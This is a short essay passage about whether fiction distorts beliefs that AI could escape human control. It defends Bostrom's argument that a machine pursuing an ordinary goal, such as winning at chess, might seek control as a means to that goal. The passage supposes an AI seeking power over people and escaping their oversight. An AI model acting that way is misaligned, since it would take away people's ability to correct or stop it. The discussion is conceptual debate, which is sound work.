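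This is mostly right, but the origin of an idea can matter when we count how many people believe it. Agreement among five engineers is some evidence that an AI system could escape human control if each reached that conclusion independently, from their own work. If all five got the idea from the same film, their agreement is hardly more evidence than one engineer's opinion. The best response is to ask them for reasons that don't depend on the film, as Szilard's reasons didn't depend on Wells.

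Fiction can also mislead people who reject the arguments. Grba argues against Bostrom that we have no reason to believe a program built to pursue a fixed goal could, without human input, define the concept of domination and make it its ultimate purpose. That is a fair criticism of a film in which a machine's ultimate goal is to rule the world. But in Bostrom's argument, the machine seeks control only as a means to some other goal, even one as ordinary as winning at chess. A critic has to show that control wouldn't help the machine reach that goal, that the machine couldn't work out that control would help, or that people could stop it from seeking control.
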